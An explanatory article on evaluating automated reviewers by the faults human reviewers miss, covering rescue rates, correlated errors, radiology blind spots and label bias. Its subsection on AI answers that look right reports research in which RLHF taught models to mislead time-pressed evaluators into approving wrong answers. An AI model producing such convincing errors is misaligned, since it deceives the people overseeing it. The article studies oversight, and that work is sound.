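# Aiming automated review at the errors human reviewers miss

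## What does it mean to judge an automated reviewer by the errors people miss?

An automated reviewer is an AI system that checks a piece of work and flags suspected faults. The work may be a computer program, a medical scan, a social media post or an answer from another AI system. Usually a human reviewer, such as a programmer, radiologist, moderator or paid rater, checks the same work and approves or rejects it. The oversight pipeline is the sequence of checks that an output goes through, before or after it takes effect.

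OpenAI uses an automated reviewer on its own software, which both people and AI systems write. The reviewer comments on every pull request (a proposed change to a program). Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) reported in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that code authors made changes in response to 52.7% of the comments.

People usually judge an automated reviewer by how often it is right across all cases, but they can instead judge it by how often it is right where the human reviewer is wrong. Flagging a fault the human would have caught anyway changes little, so an extra check is useful mostly in the cases the human gets wrong. One automated reviewer can do better than another on the first measure and worse on the second.

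### The measures and the four cells

Overall accuracy is the share of all cases that a reviewer judges correctly, regardless of who else judges them. Recall, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of real faults that the reviewer flags. Precision is the share of its flags that point to real faults. Raising recall tends to lower precision, because a reviewer that flags on weaker suspicion finds more faults but also raises more false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues deliberately accepted lower recall for higher precision, because programmers bypass a tool that wastes their time.

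An evaluator can compute any of these from only the reviewer's verdicts and a reference standard, which is the best available determination of the truth. Other measures also need the human reviewer's verdicts on the same cases. The rescue rate is the share of the human reviewer's errors on which the automated reviewer is right. When those errors are missed faults, the rescue rate is the automated reviewer's recall on them. A joint miss is a fault that both reviewers miss.

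Complementarity is a stricter idea. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) defines it as a team being more accurate than either the AI or the person acting alone. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which only 30% of cases reached it.

Everything in the comparison comes from one small table, which sorts each case by who judged it correctly.

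| | Automated reviewer right | Automated reviewer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Human reviewer right** | Both right | Only the human right |
| **Human reviewer wrong** | Only the AI right | Both wrong |

Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, used this table for pairs of computer classifiers and called the share of cases in the bottom right cell the "double fault". Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, want hospitals to fill in the table before they adopt a language model. Clinicians would record their diagnosis before seeing the model's, the hospital would run a fixed version of the model on the same information, and evaluators would score both against the reference standard.

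An automated reviewer's overall accuracy doesn't show whether its errors fall on cases that people get right or on cases that people also get wrong. A person can correct the first kind of error, but nobody is there to correct the second. Amoei and colleagues give the example of two models with the same 90% accuracy, one of which makes its mistakes on the cases clinicians get wrong, while the other gets those cases right.

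### Two reviewers compared

Suppose a person checks 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are faulty, and catches 70 of the faulty ones but misses 30. For simplicity, assume this person never rejects a sound output. The organisation can add one of two automated reviewers, A or B. Their verdicts on the 100 faulty outputs are as follows.

| Faulty outputs | With reviewer A | With reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Both catch the fault | 68 | 36 |
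| Only the person catches it | 2 | 34 |
| Only the automated reviewer catches it | 12 | 24 |
| Both miss it | 18 | 6 |

Each automated reviewer also raises 45 false alarms, so each is right about 855 of the 900 sound outputs. A catches 80 faults, so it is right on 935 of the 1,000 outputs, an accuracy of 93.5%. B catches 60 and is right on 915, or 91.5%. A's precision is 64% (80 of 125 flags) and B's is 57% (60 of 105), so A scores higher on accuracy, precision and recall.

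The person alone catches 70 faults. Adding A raises the total to 82, and adding B raises it to 94. Of the 30 faults the person misses, A catches 12, a rescue rate of 40%, and B catches 24, a rate of 80%. The person had already found most of what A finds. Someone working through A's flags reads about ten for every new fault, compared with four or five for B's.

Without the human reviewer, A is again better than B, missing 20 faults to B's 40. B is a poor reviewer on its own but happens to complement this particular person.

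The result therefore depends on the colleague actually reviewing the outputs. Suppose the person examines only a share *s* of them, chosen at random, and approves the rest unread. The pair with A then catches 80 + 2*s* faults on average, and the pair with B catches 60 + 34*s*. The pair with B catches more only when *s* exceeds 62.5%, so A is the better choice for an organisation whose staff approve half their queue unread.

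Rescues also help only if the team acts on the flags. Even if the team acted on all 12 of A's rescues, B would still lead as long as the team acted on more than half of B's 24. But a person may be quick to dismiss these flags, because each one marks something they have already looked at and passed. The example also assumes that the person catches the same 70 faults whether or not an automated reviewer is present, though people who see AI advice often judge differently afterwards.

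"Acting on" a flag has to mean investigating it. If the pipeline rejected everything that either reviewer flagged, it would throw out 45 sound outputs, and its overall accuracy would be 93.7% with A or 94.9% with B, compared with 97% for the person alone. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) call this rule "diagnostic alertness" and expect it to do well where faults are common. Faults are rare here, and the rule makes the pipeline less accurate even though it catches more of them. If a careful second look dismisses all the false alarms, accuracy rises to 98.2% with A and 99.4% with B, and both pairs achieve complementarity in the strict sense.

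### How much reviewers overlap with people in practice

A and B are hypothetical, but rescue rates can be calculated from real counts that Campagner and colleagues published for seven clinical studies. Clinicians in these studies judged each case unaided before they saw an AI verdict, and their errors included both missed disease and false alarms. The AI was right in 80% of judgements in a study of knee MRI scans and 81% in a study of inflammatory lesions of the small bowel. The clinicians' unaided accuracy was also similar, at 76% and 78%. Yet the AI was right on 77% of the clinicians' errors in the knee study and only 54% in the bowel study. Both AI systems were simulated, so the gap is evidence that systems with nearly equal accuracy can have very different rescue rates, but it is weaker evidence about how commercial products differ. In a study of bowel lesions on colonoscopy video, a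 real AI tool was right in 73% of judgements overall and on 44% of the endoscopists' errors.

Results are similar for checking AI outputs. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected human and AI verdicts on 3,957 items, including cases of deception and unsafe actions by AI agents. Panels of three online raters were right on 62.5% of the items, and Anthropic's model Sonnet was right on 65.3%. The panels alone were right on 12.7%, and the model alone on 15.5%. These figures imply that both were wrong on 22% of the items, and that the model was right on about 41% of those the panels got wrong.

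In all of these examples, the AI did worse on the cases people got wrong than it did overall, sometimes by a wide margin. One plausible reason is that some cases are hard for everybody. Amoei and colleagues point to a software engineering experiment by Knight and Leveson (1986), who ran a million tests on each of 27 independently developed versions of a program. The versions failed on the same tests much more often than expected by chance.

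The correlation between two reviewers' errors puts a number on this overlap. Guo and colleagues define it over two yes-or-no variables, "the human is wrong" and "the AI is wrong". If the human's error rate is $e_H$, the machine's is $e_M$ and the correlation is $\rho$, then

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = e_H e_M + \rho\sqrt{e_H(1-e_H)\,e_M(1-e_M)}$$

When $\rho$ is zero, the errors are independent, and the chance of a joint error is the product of the two error rates. For the 100 faulty outputs, the formula gives a correlation of about 0.65 between the person's errors and A's, and about −0.27 between the person's and B's. The negative value means that B is less likely to miss an output the person missed than one the person caught. This example is generous to B, since Shi and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.41 between people and models across their items, and 0.60 between the two AI models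 they compared.

B would keep its lead under a less generous assumption. If its misses were independent of the person's, B would catch 18 of the faults the person missed, and the pair would catch 88 in total, compared with 82 for the person and A. B loses its lead once its correlation with the person reaches about 0.27. If both reviewers had the same correlation with the person, say 0.41, A would be the better choice both alone and paired with the person. Looking past overall accuracy is therefore justified only if candidate reviewers differ in how much their misses overlap with people's, and by enough to outweigh their differences in accuracy.

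The paired record is needed because separate detection rates don't determine how many hazards both reviewers miss. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, objects to a laboratory-safety benchmark whose creators judged AI models unsafe because they identified fewer than 70% of hazards. Radpour correctly points out that a human-AI pair fails only when both miss the same hazard, and projects that if a researcher spots 80% of hazards and an AI assistant spots 70%, just 6% will escape. But the 6% is 20% times 30%, which holds only for independent errors. The real figure could lie anywhere from zero to 20%, and at a correlation of 0.41 it would be about 13.5%. Multiplying also amounts to judging the AI by its overall recall again, because under independence the AI with higher recall always makes the better partner.

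The parties' own confidence can't replace the missing data either, even when it is calibrated, meaning that when a party gives a 70% chance of a fault, there is a fault 70% of the time. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that any fixed rule for combining calibrated probabilities into a verdict will in some situations do worse than the least accurate party, unless it essentially always follows the same party. Someone who is reliably 95% sure across all cases may be right far less often in the cases where a colleague disagrees. The theorem makes an exception for a party that is completely certain, so one safe arrangement is to let one party decide and the other override only obvious mistakes. Any other arrangement needs either independent errors or data on how the two parties' verdicts jointly relate to the truth.

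### Scoring, training and placement

"Aim the reviewer at what people miss" can mean three different things, and an organisation can do any one of them without the others.

Aiming automated review at the errors people miss can mean *scoring* reviewers on those errors. This changes how we choose between systems, not the systems themselves, and in the example it favors B over A. The misses are hard to find because most collections of known faults contain only those that somebody noticed. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that one of their test sets "only includes issues humans have already identified", so it can't be used to determine whether a new finding is correct. If the test set in the example held only the 70 faults that the person caught, A would score 97% and B 51%. Measuring agreement with human reviewers has the same problem. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review (2026)* compares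 AI and human reviews of student data-analysis projects by the share of human points that the AI also raised, and warns that a point outside the overlap may be an AI error or may be something the humans missed.

Developers can train an automated reviewer on human misses, for instance by giving more weight to cases that people get wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, made an influential argument for training an AI with its human partner in mind, comparing this to doubles tennis, where the best-ranked player may not be the best partner. However, their model assumes that the person either accepts the AI's recommendation or solves the task alone, and is equally accurate on every case, so the method has no human blind spots to target. Training this way usually raised the team's expected benefit, but often lowered the benefit measured on test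 cases.

An automated reviewer can also be placed after the human reviewers and sent only the cases they have approved. The review *Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging* describes an example from breast screening, a retrospective Swedish study by Dembrower and colleagues (2020) in which an AI system scored mammograms for signs of cancer. If two radiologists had read a scan as negative but the AI's score was above a set threshold, the woman would go on to further assessment, such as an MRI scan.

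Placement works with any reviewer, and it changes how the reviewers score. In the example, the person approves 930 of the 1,000 outputs, and 30 of those are faulty. A is right on 93.2% of the 930 and B on 94.5%, so B now ranks first on plain accuracy. But precision drops sharply because the remaining faults are rare. Only 12 of A's 57 flags are correct (21%), and 24 of B's 69 (35%), so whoever handles the flags will spend most of their time on false alarms.

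### The case for overall accuracy

There is a reasonable case for building the most accurate reviewer possible without studying human blind spots, because high enough recall covers them anyway. The faults that both reviewers miss can never outnumber those the automated reviewer misses, so if it misses only 5 of the 100 faults, it must catch at least 25 of the 30 the person misses, however correlated their misses are. This guarantee is weak, though, unless the automated reviewer misses far fewer faults than the person does. A misses 20, so it is guaranteed to catch only 10 of the person's 30 misses, and it catches 12.

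People may also have little to add where the machine is far ahead. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compared GPT-5-mini with online participants on questions of knowledge, factual accuracy, long documents and deception. The model led by about 19 percentage points. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the items, and choosing between their answers by confidence raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%. In such a setting, improving the model's overall accuracy would probably help more than matching it to the errors people miss. However, the participants were not specialists, and some of the questions came from graduate-level science tests. People and models were nearly level on the items that Shi and colleagues chose because both make mistakes on them.

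A single general measure also takes fewer cases to estimate precisely. Overall accuracy in the example rests on 1,000 cases and the rescue rate on 30, so a 95% confidence interval for A's rescue rate runs from about 25% to 58%. Amoei and colleagues faced the same problem with their proposal that a hospital accept a model only if the data show with confidence that its joint errors with clinicians are no more than 1.2 times the number expected by chance. At the error rates in their worked example, a model whose errors were independent of the clinicians' would pass in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, and in 60% of audits with 20,000.

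Both rescue rate and overall accuracy can be gamed. A reviewer that flags every output has a perfect rescue rate but is useless, as its overall accuracy of 10% in the example shows. When faults are rare, a reviewer can get high overall accuracy by never flagging anything. In the example it would score 90%, a point and a half below B. A rescue rate is meaningful only at a stated number of false alarms, which is why A and B raise 45 each.

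The errors people miss also change over time, because they depend on who is reviewing and what tools they have. An automated reviewer fitted to this year's staff may suit next year's badly, while a generally accurate one stays useful even if the staff leave. Change is a problem for measuring overall accuracy too, because a team that tracked nothing else would record any average improvement as progress. Amoei and colleagues point out that a model can improve on average while its errors shift towards the cases that clinicians also get wrong.

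Kuncheva and Whitaker tested ten measures of how much classifiers in a group differ from one another, and found that with real data the measures predicted the group's accuracy poorly. The double-fault measure was among the better predictors of the majority vote's accuracy. These groups combined several programs, mostly by vote, but a person and an automated reviewer don't work together that way. The result is mainly a reason not to seek difference for its own sake. B differs from the person on 58 of the 100 faults, and on 34 of those B is wrong and the person is right.

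## Which errors do human reviewers miss repeatedly, and why?

An automated reviewer is worth having only if the person it works with would keep missing the same faults. People miss some faults by chance, as when a programmer's attention drifts. Any competent second reader, including the same person on another day, catches many of these lapses. A blind spot is a kind of fault that reviewers miss repeatedly, and catching it takes a reader that misses different kinds of fault.

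### Telling lapses from blind spots

Psychologists separate the two by showing people the same picture twice. Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024), in *Errors in visual search*, asked volunteers to find a letter T among Ls and repeated every display in shuffled order. Let $P_1$ and $P_2$ be the shares of targets a person misses on the first and second showing, and $P_{12}$ the share missed both times. If all the misses are lapses, $P_{12}$ equals $P_1 \times P_2$. If they are all blind spots, it equals the smaller of $P_1$ and $P_2$. In between, the share of targets that the person cannot find on either showing is

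$$d=\frac{P_{12}-P_1P_2}{1-P_1-P_2+P_{12}}$$

Suppose a reviewer misses 30 of 100 faults on each of two readings, and 20 of them both times. Then $d$ is 0.11 divided by 0.60, or about 18%. Roughly 18 of the faults are blind spots, and the other 12 misses on each reading are lapses, scattered at random over the remaining 82 faults. A third reading would leave just under 19 faults unfound, and further readings would never bring that number below about 18. If all 30 misses had been lapses, two readings would have left 9 faults instead of 20, and three would have left about 3.

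When the letters were white on plain grey, Li and colleagues couldn't distinguish $d$ from zero, so people were missing these clear targets more or less at random. They then varied the letters' contrast and put them on a mottled background, roughly like the texture of a mammogram. This time only some of the misses were random, and the faint letters produced most of the repeated ones.

Difficulty alone doesn't create a blind spot. *In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic* (Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues, 2024) reports a task in which all the letters were bright but some were crowded together. People missed 31% of the crowded targets and 22% of the isolated ones. The share missed on both of two looks was only 30% (crowded) and 20% (isolated) of the way from the rate expected if misses were random to the rate expected if people missed the same targets each time. At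 those rates, a second look at 100 crowded targets would cut the misses from 31 to about 16.

Repeated misses seem to come from the target, not the scene around it. In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, Hulleman, Sergi and Wolfe (2026) showed 22 people displays with two Ts, presenting each display twice. When one T was faint, people missed at least one T each time on 17.8% of the displays, compared with 4.8% when both were bright. The increase came from people missing the same T twice, usually the faint one.

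People often miss faint targets because they never look at them. Li and colleagues tried a dot that jumped around the screen and a window that moved across it, but neither reduced misses. Drawing a box around every letter, target or not, did reduce misses, mostly repeated ones. In an eye-tracking follow-up, Li, Wolfe and Hulleman (*Errors in visual search*, 2025) found that the boxes drew people's eyes to faint letters they had been skipping.

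All of this concerns one person looking twice at letters on a screen. If two people miss different errors, pairing them is enough. An automated reviewer helps more with errors that people miss in common, so it matters whether the causes of misses affect everyone in the same way.

### Rare faults

Faults are rare in most review queues, and people miss a larger share of them when they are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005). According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

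The same happens to specialists at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed at about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six of them later read all 100 cases in one session, where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%. The settings also differed in other ways, since one was a clinic and the other a laboratory exercise. But lack of effort is unlikely to explain the difference, because the radiologists did worse when they thought the patients were real.

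In the later session, all six readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and each of the other eight was found by at least one reader. The misses look like lapses, but only one radiologist saw each case in the clinic, so the experiment can't show whether a colleague working through the same queue would have missed it too.

A second reviewer would probably miss some of the same errors as the first. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets are rare, people want more evidence before they report one, while their ability to tell targets from non-targets doesn't measurably change. The shift in this threshold averaged 1.8 standard deviations, but small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, so the true figure may be lower. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices.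 Two people working through the same queue will therefore both be reluctant to flag borderline cases, and adding the second person catches fewer extra errors than it would if their misses were independent.

Feedback can make this worse. The shift was larger in experiments where people learned after every case whether they had been right, perhaps because most of the feedback was that they had been right to pass. An automated reviewer that judges each case separately against a fixed threshold shouldn't drift like this, though someone still has to choose the threshold and accept the false alarms.

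Some misses of rare targets are due only to haste. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that people often knew a target was there but had already pressed the wrong key, and that they corrected the mistake when they had the chance. An undo button is enough to fix those misses. Haste is less likely to explain the mammogram result, since a radiologist writing up a case has more time to reconsider than a volunteer pressing keys.

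### One fault hides another

Radiologists who find one abnormality in an image become more likely to miss the next, an effect known as satisfaction of search. *Satisfaction of search* (Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied this effect by hiding semi-transparent faces in photographs of forests. Each scene came in three versions, with an obvious face, a faint face or both, so the faint face was identical whether it appeared alone or with an obvious one. Sixty volunteers found the faint face 58.3% of the time when it was alone and 48.1% of the time when an obvious face was also present. For 18 radiologists, the figures were 68.5% and 50.0%.

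Stopping early explains much of why people miss a faint target after finding an obvious one. Volunteers who missed a lone faint face searched for 16.5 seconds before giving up, while those who found the obvious face and missed the faint one searched for 12.8. After a first find, some people kept looking for about 2 seconds and others for 21, and those who stopped sooner tended to show a larger drop in detecting the faint face. A second reviewer who searches longer would catch some of these misses. However, the radiologists were looking for ghosts rather than tumours, and earlier experiments with real X-rays gave conflicting results on whether early stopping is the cause.

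A person can also miss a fault because they are looking for something else. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again* (2013), Drew, Võ and Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search CT scans for lung nodules. They had put a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty of the radiologists didn't report it, and eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked straight at it.

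The review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* found only five radiology papers on the effect, some of which used medically relevant findings, such as a large breast mass, instead of an irrelevant object like a gorilla. Clinical records suggest that something similar happens in practice. *Missed and Detected Incidental Breast Cancers on Contrast Enhanced Chest CT* covers 84 breast cancers visible on chest CT scans, of which the original radiologists had missed 64.3%. Three radiologists who re-read the scans knowing that the patients had cancer reached accuracies of 81% to 90%. Hindsight inflates those figures, and the missed cancers tended to be small or faint, so inattention is only part of the explanation.

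This is closer to a shared blind spot, because reviewers with the same assignment have the same reason to overlook the same things. Adding another radiologist who is also looking for lung nodules does little to prevent a missed breast cancer.

### Long sessions

Attention also declines with time on task. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that similar trouble is likely when people supervise AI, but does not test this. Its example is a fleet of autonomous vehicles so uneventful to watch that a normal person's mind wanders.

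Misses from fatigue should be lapses, since they depend on when a case comes up, not on what is in it. But if two tired people read a batch in the same order, they will lapse on the same cases. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) tested this in a randomised trial of breast screening in England with about 1.2 million women. In half of the batches, the two radiologists read the cases in opposite orders, so that each would be fresh where the other was tired. Radiologists detected cancer in 0.88% of women when the orders were opposite and 0.87% when they were the same. This suggests that fatigue is not a major source of joint misses in work organised like this, but the batches were short, with a median of 35 cases, so the trial is weak evidence about a moderator's eight-hour shift.

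### Security flaws in code

Programmers reviewing code mostly ask whether it works, and can easily forget to consider how an attacker might exploit it. Braz and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, studied a flaw in which a program accepts outside data without checking that it is safe, which can let an attacker send commands to a database. They asked 146 participants to review code that contained the flaw, then told those who missed it that a vulnerability was present and let them look again. Many then found it, but 60 people, 41% of all participants, still could not.

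The warning separates two reasons for missing the flaw that are otherwise hard to tell apart. People who found it once they had been warned could recognise it but hadn't been looking for it, much like the radiologists who missed the gorilla. The other 60 apparently couldn't recognise it, so more attention won't help them.

A simple instruction can help reviewers who miss vulnerabilities because they aren't looking for them. In *Less is More* (2022), Braz and colleagues ran a review experiment with 150 participants and reported that asking them to focus on security raised the probability of finding a vulnerability eightfold. Adding a security checklist brought no significant further gain, even when tailored to the code under review. An organisation should probably try the instruction before it builds an automated reviewer for the same purpose. It's less clear how long the benefit would last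 in daily work, where most changes contain no vulnerability and reviewers would learn to expect none.

### AI answers that look right

Unlike the faults discussed so far, errors in AI outputs can be shaped by what reviewers miss. Developers often train models on human approval, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A wrong answer earns a higher reward when evaluators approve it than when they catch the error, so training can favour the errors they overlook.

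*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) demonstrated this. Evaluators had three to ten minutes to judge models' answers to questions about long passages, or their solutions to programming problems, from before and after RLHF. The training made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. The rate at which evaluators approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading questions and 18.3% on the programming problems. Nobody had told the models to deceive, but the training rewarded whatever people short of time approved.

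Those models are now old, and the experiment doesn't establish how large the effect is in current ones. The 2026 data from Shi and colleagues show more recently where people go wrong, though the raters there answered the questions themselves rather than judging text trained to convince them. Panels correctly judged 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans by AI agents without help, so people are not weak at every kind of review. On a large share of the bias and fairness items, people were wrong and the model was right. On deception, people were more often right where the model was wrong. An automated reviewer aimed at the errors people miss would have more to contribute on bias and fairness, although that set had only 120 items.

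### Which blind spots do people share?

Few studies compare several people on the same missed cases. *Incidental Malignancies in the Emergency Department* did so with nine tumours that emergency physicians had missed on CT scans. Ten physicians looked at the nine cases, and each found between two and four. The paper attributes the misses to the cases rather than to individual expertise, because the physicians' scores did not differ significantly. Similar scores alone can't establish that, since each physician could have found different tumours. The stronger evidence is that new readers again missed most of the nine, while radiologists, who are trained differently, had identified all of them in their formal reports. Nine cases is very few, but a blind spot shared by emergency physicians would produce this pattern, and another emergency physician would probably have missed most of these tumours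 too.

The mammogram experiment suggests the opposite, since all six readers found nearly half of the missed cancers once cancer was common. Individual habits also matter. *Radiomic analysis of cohort-specific diagnostic errors in reading dense mammograms* grouped radiologists by their false alarms, but six readers in one cohort and two in the other did not fit any group.

*Why we still miss breast cancers* reports that nearly half of all missed breast cancers are visible in retrospect on earlier images. This common statistic is of limited use for identifying repeated errors, because someone who knows where the cancer is will find it whether the first reader missed it through a lapse or a blind spot.

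### Plausible targets for an automated reviewer

The evidence best supports aiming automated review at the faint faults that people skip. An automated reviewer might help here even if it judges poorly, because putting boxes around every letter worked without identifying the target. But faint faults may also be hard for machines, which would fit the finding that AI systems tend to do worse on the cases people get wrong.

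Faults outside the human reviewer's assignment may be easier for a machine to catch. A programmer checking whether a change works can miss a security hole that isn't subtle, and someone reading a lung scan can miss a breast mass in the same way. An automated reviewer assigned to look for such faults doesn't share the person's reason for overlooking them. It also doesn't share the person's reason for missing a second fault next to an obvious one, provided it examines the whole output instead of stopping at its first finding. Borderline faults in a queue where faults are rare are also a reasonable target, though looking for them produces more false alarms.

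Convincing but wrong AI answers are probably the most valuable target for automated review and the least certain one. Human reviewers with the same time limits and the same idea of what a good answer looks like tend to approve the same mistakes, so adding more such reviewers helps little. But an automated reviewer trained on their approvals may have learned to approve those mistakes too.

Reviewers' lapses on clear faults are more or less random, so catching them doesn't require a specialised reviewer. An organisation whose staff mostly make this kind of error should compare automated reviewers by overall recall and choose A over B.

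## How can errors that people missed be found and counted?

To choose between reviewers like A and B, an organisation needs to know which faults its staff missed. Its ordinary records don't identify them, because they contain the staff's own verdicts. If an evaluator treats those verdicts as the correct answers, the evaluator will count every missed fault as sound and penalise an automated reviewer for finding one.

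In the example of 1,000 outputs, the 24 faults that only B catches would count as false alarms. B's precision would fall from 57% to 34%, and A's from 64% to 54%. A's lead in overall accuracy would grow from 2 percentage points to more than 4. Neither reviewer's rescue rate could be calculated, because the person never makes a mistake according to these labels.

### What human labels hide

Human and automated reviewers' comments can overlap very little. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compares ChatGPT's comments on code changes with those of human reviewers. Of ChatGPT's 1,290 comments, 1,189 matched nothing a human had written, so an evaluator who accepted only comments that matched a human's would count 92% of ChatGPT's as wrong. Some of the unmatched comments surely were wrong, but the researchers, who hadn't worked on the projects,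 found it hard to tell which ones mattered.

Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, checked how often a dataset's label is wrong when a model disagrees with it. They had a group of language models re-label samples from four datasets whose labels record whether one text is consistent with another. Two experts then judged each item where the models disagreed with the original label, without seeing either answer. Between 6% and 21% of the labels turned out to be wrong, and correcting them raised the models' measured performance by up to 15%. The experts sided with the models in about six of every ten disagreements in the dialogue dataset, but in fewer than three of every ten in the paraphrase dataset.

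This method finds errors that the human labellers missed and the models caught, but not errors that both missed. Nobody rechecked the original label when the models agreed with it, so any mistake the models shared with the labellers stayed in the reference standard.

Software researchers have the same trouble with bugs that surface years late. *On the Need of Removing Last Releases of Data* (2020) uses the word "snoring" for code that looks free of defects only because nobody has found its bug yet. Snoring lowered the recall of programs that predict where defects are, and probably hid which program was best. *The Impact of Dormant Defects on Defect Prediction* (2021) points out that a late discovery can correct a label from "sound" to "faulty" but never the reverse. Leaving out the newest releases, whose bugs have had the least time to surface, made the predictions more accurate.

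In breast screening studies, the choice of labels can determine whether AI or radiologists appear to perform better. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* (Kühl, Elhakim and colleagues, 2023) compared a commercial AI system on 249,402 Danish screenings with the first of the two radiologists who had read each one. The share of cancers each detected depended on which cancers were counted.

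| Cancers counted | First radiologist | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Only those found through screening | 84.9% | 79.1% |
| Also those diagnosed before the next screening, within two years | 63.5% | 63.6% |
| Also those found at the next screening or up to seven years later | 31.5% | 35.9% |

The middle row shows a tie because the researchers set the AI's threshold to match the radiologists there. The radiologist does better when only cancers that radiologists found are counted, but the AI does better once later cancers are included. The last row is also an imperfect measure, since some tumours diagnosed years later may not have existed at the time of the scan.

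### Where better labels come from

Later outcomes can expose faults that every reviewer missed, but a bad outcome doesn't always mean that reviewers missed something. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, Moshina, Larsen and colleagues (2026) studied 46 interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between one screening and the next. Three radiologists re-examined the screening scans, knowing where each tumour had turned up. They judged that eight cancers had been obvious, ten had shown subtle signs that wouldn't necessarily have justified calling the woman back, and nineteen had shown nothing suspicious. Counting all 46 as misses by the original readers would overstate the number of misses by a factor of about two and a half to six, depending on whether the subtle cases count.

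Even the radiologists' judgement is uncertain. Earlier reviews of this kind estimated that readers had missed 4% to 40% of interval cancers, depending on the method. Radiologists who know that a cancer was later found may be more likely to count it as missed, as *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* acknowledges about its own review. Follow-up also has gaps. Only seven of the 13 studies in the review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* traced women with clear scans through a cancer registry.

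Evaluators can avoid the wait by seeding errors. They know a planted error is there even if every reviewer misses it, so they can easily count joint misses. But planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) asked 12 language models to review code for computer chips, with real and artificial bugs in the same 42 designs. The models missed 28 of 504 real bugs, which other AI models had made while writing the code, and only 9 of 504 artificial ones. Mahmud suggests that a single swapped operator stands out, whereas a real bug sits in code that a model generated to look right. If so, seeding is least reliable for convincing mistakes, which are among the most valuable targets for an automated reviewer.

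Seeding is also limited to faults that somebody has thought of. It probably works best with real faults found elsewhere, like the known cancers that Evans and colleagues added to radiologists' normal workload.

An executable test can settle whether a program fails, without relying on anyone's opinion. But tests can't catch errors in behaviour they don't exercise, and they can fail sound code. Mahmud found that six of the 120 supposedly buggy designs worked correctly and failed only because of quirks in the simulation. Those six accounted for half of the bugs the models had apparently missed. Three of them made most models seem to miss 30% to 50% of the bugs from one source. After Mahmud removed them, nine of the 12 models missed none of that source's bugs.

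Wrong labels tend to collect among the cases that every reviewer seems to have missed, because reviewers who are all correct will all disagree with a wrong label. In Mahmud's cleaned-up set, all 12 models failed on only one design, and its specification contradicted the version that was supposed to be correct. An organisation looking for blind spots should recheck such cases before using them for training.

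Expert panels can judge faults that no test captures, but they are slow and expensive. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) reports that experienced engineers found labelling code review comments complex and time-consuming. A panel can also miss the same errors as the people it is checking. Other emergency physicians would have cleared most of the nine missed tumours described earlier, while radiologists found all nine. Where possible, panel members should therefore have different training from the original reviewers.

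Appeals provide another kind of label in content moderation. When a user contests a removal and a second moderator restores the post, the platform has probably found a human error with little extra work. But people appeal when a platform takes their post down, so successful appeals reveal only the false alarms that users contest and almost none of the harmful posts that moderators missed.

A flag should count as a rescue only if it points to the actual fault, because a person who investigates the wrong place may well dismiss it. One model in Mahmud's test, Llama 3.3 70B, flagged 74% of the buggy designs but correctly explained the bug in only 41%. The AI system that Moshina and colleagues tested gave a raised risk score to 27 of the 46 interval cancers but marked the right place in only 16.

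### Checking what nobody flagged

Suppose an organisation investigates only the outputs that the person or the automated reviewer flags. It learns of 82 faults with automated reviewer A and 94 with B. The person then appears to catch 85% of faults when paired with A and 74% when paired with B, though the true figure is 70%. The rescue rate becomes meaningless, because the only human misses the organisation finds are those the automated reviewer caught, so any automated reviewer that catches at least one scores 100%.

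Verification bias arises when the chance of a thorough check depends on the verdicts being evaluated. Glueck, Lamb and colleagues (2009), in *Bias in trials comparing paired continuous tests*, modelled a trial in which everyone takes two screening tests, but only people with a suspicious result or later symptoms get a biopsy. Both tests typically look much more sensitive than they are. One test's sensitivity can be inflated more than the other's, so researchers may pick the worse test.

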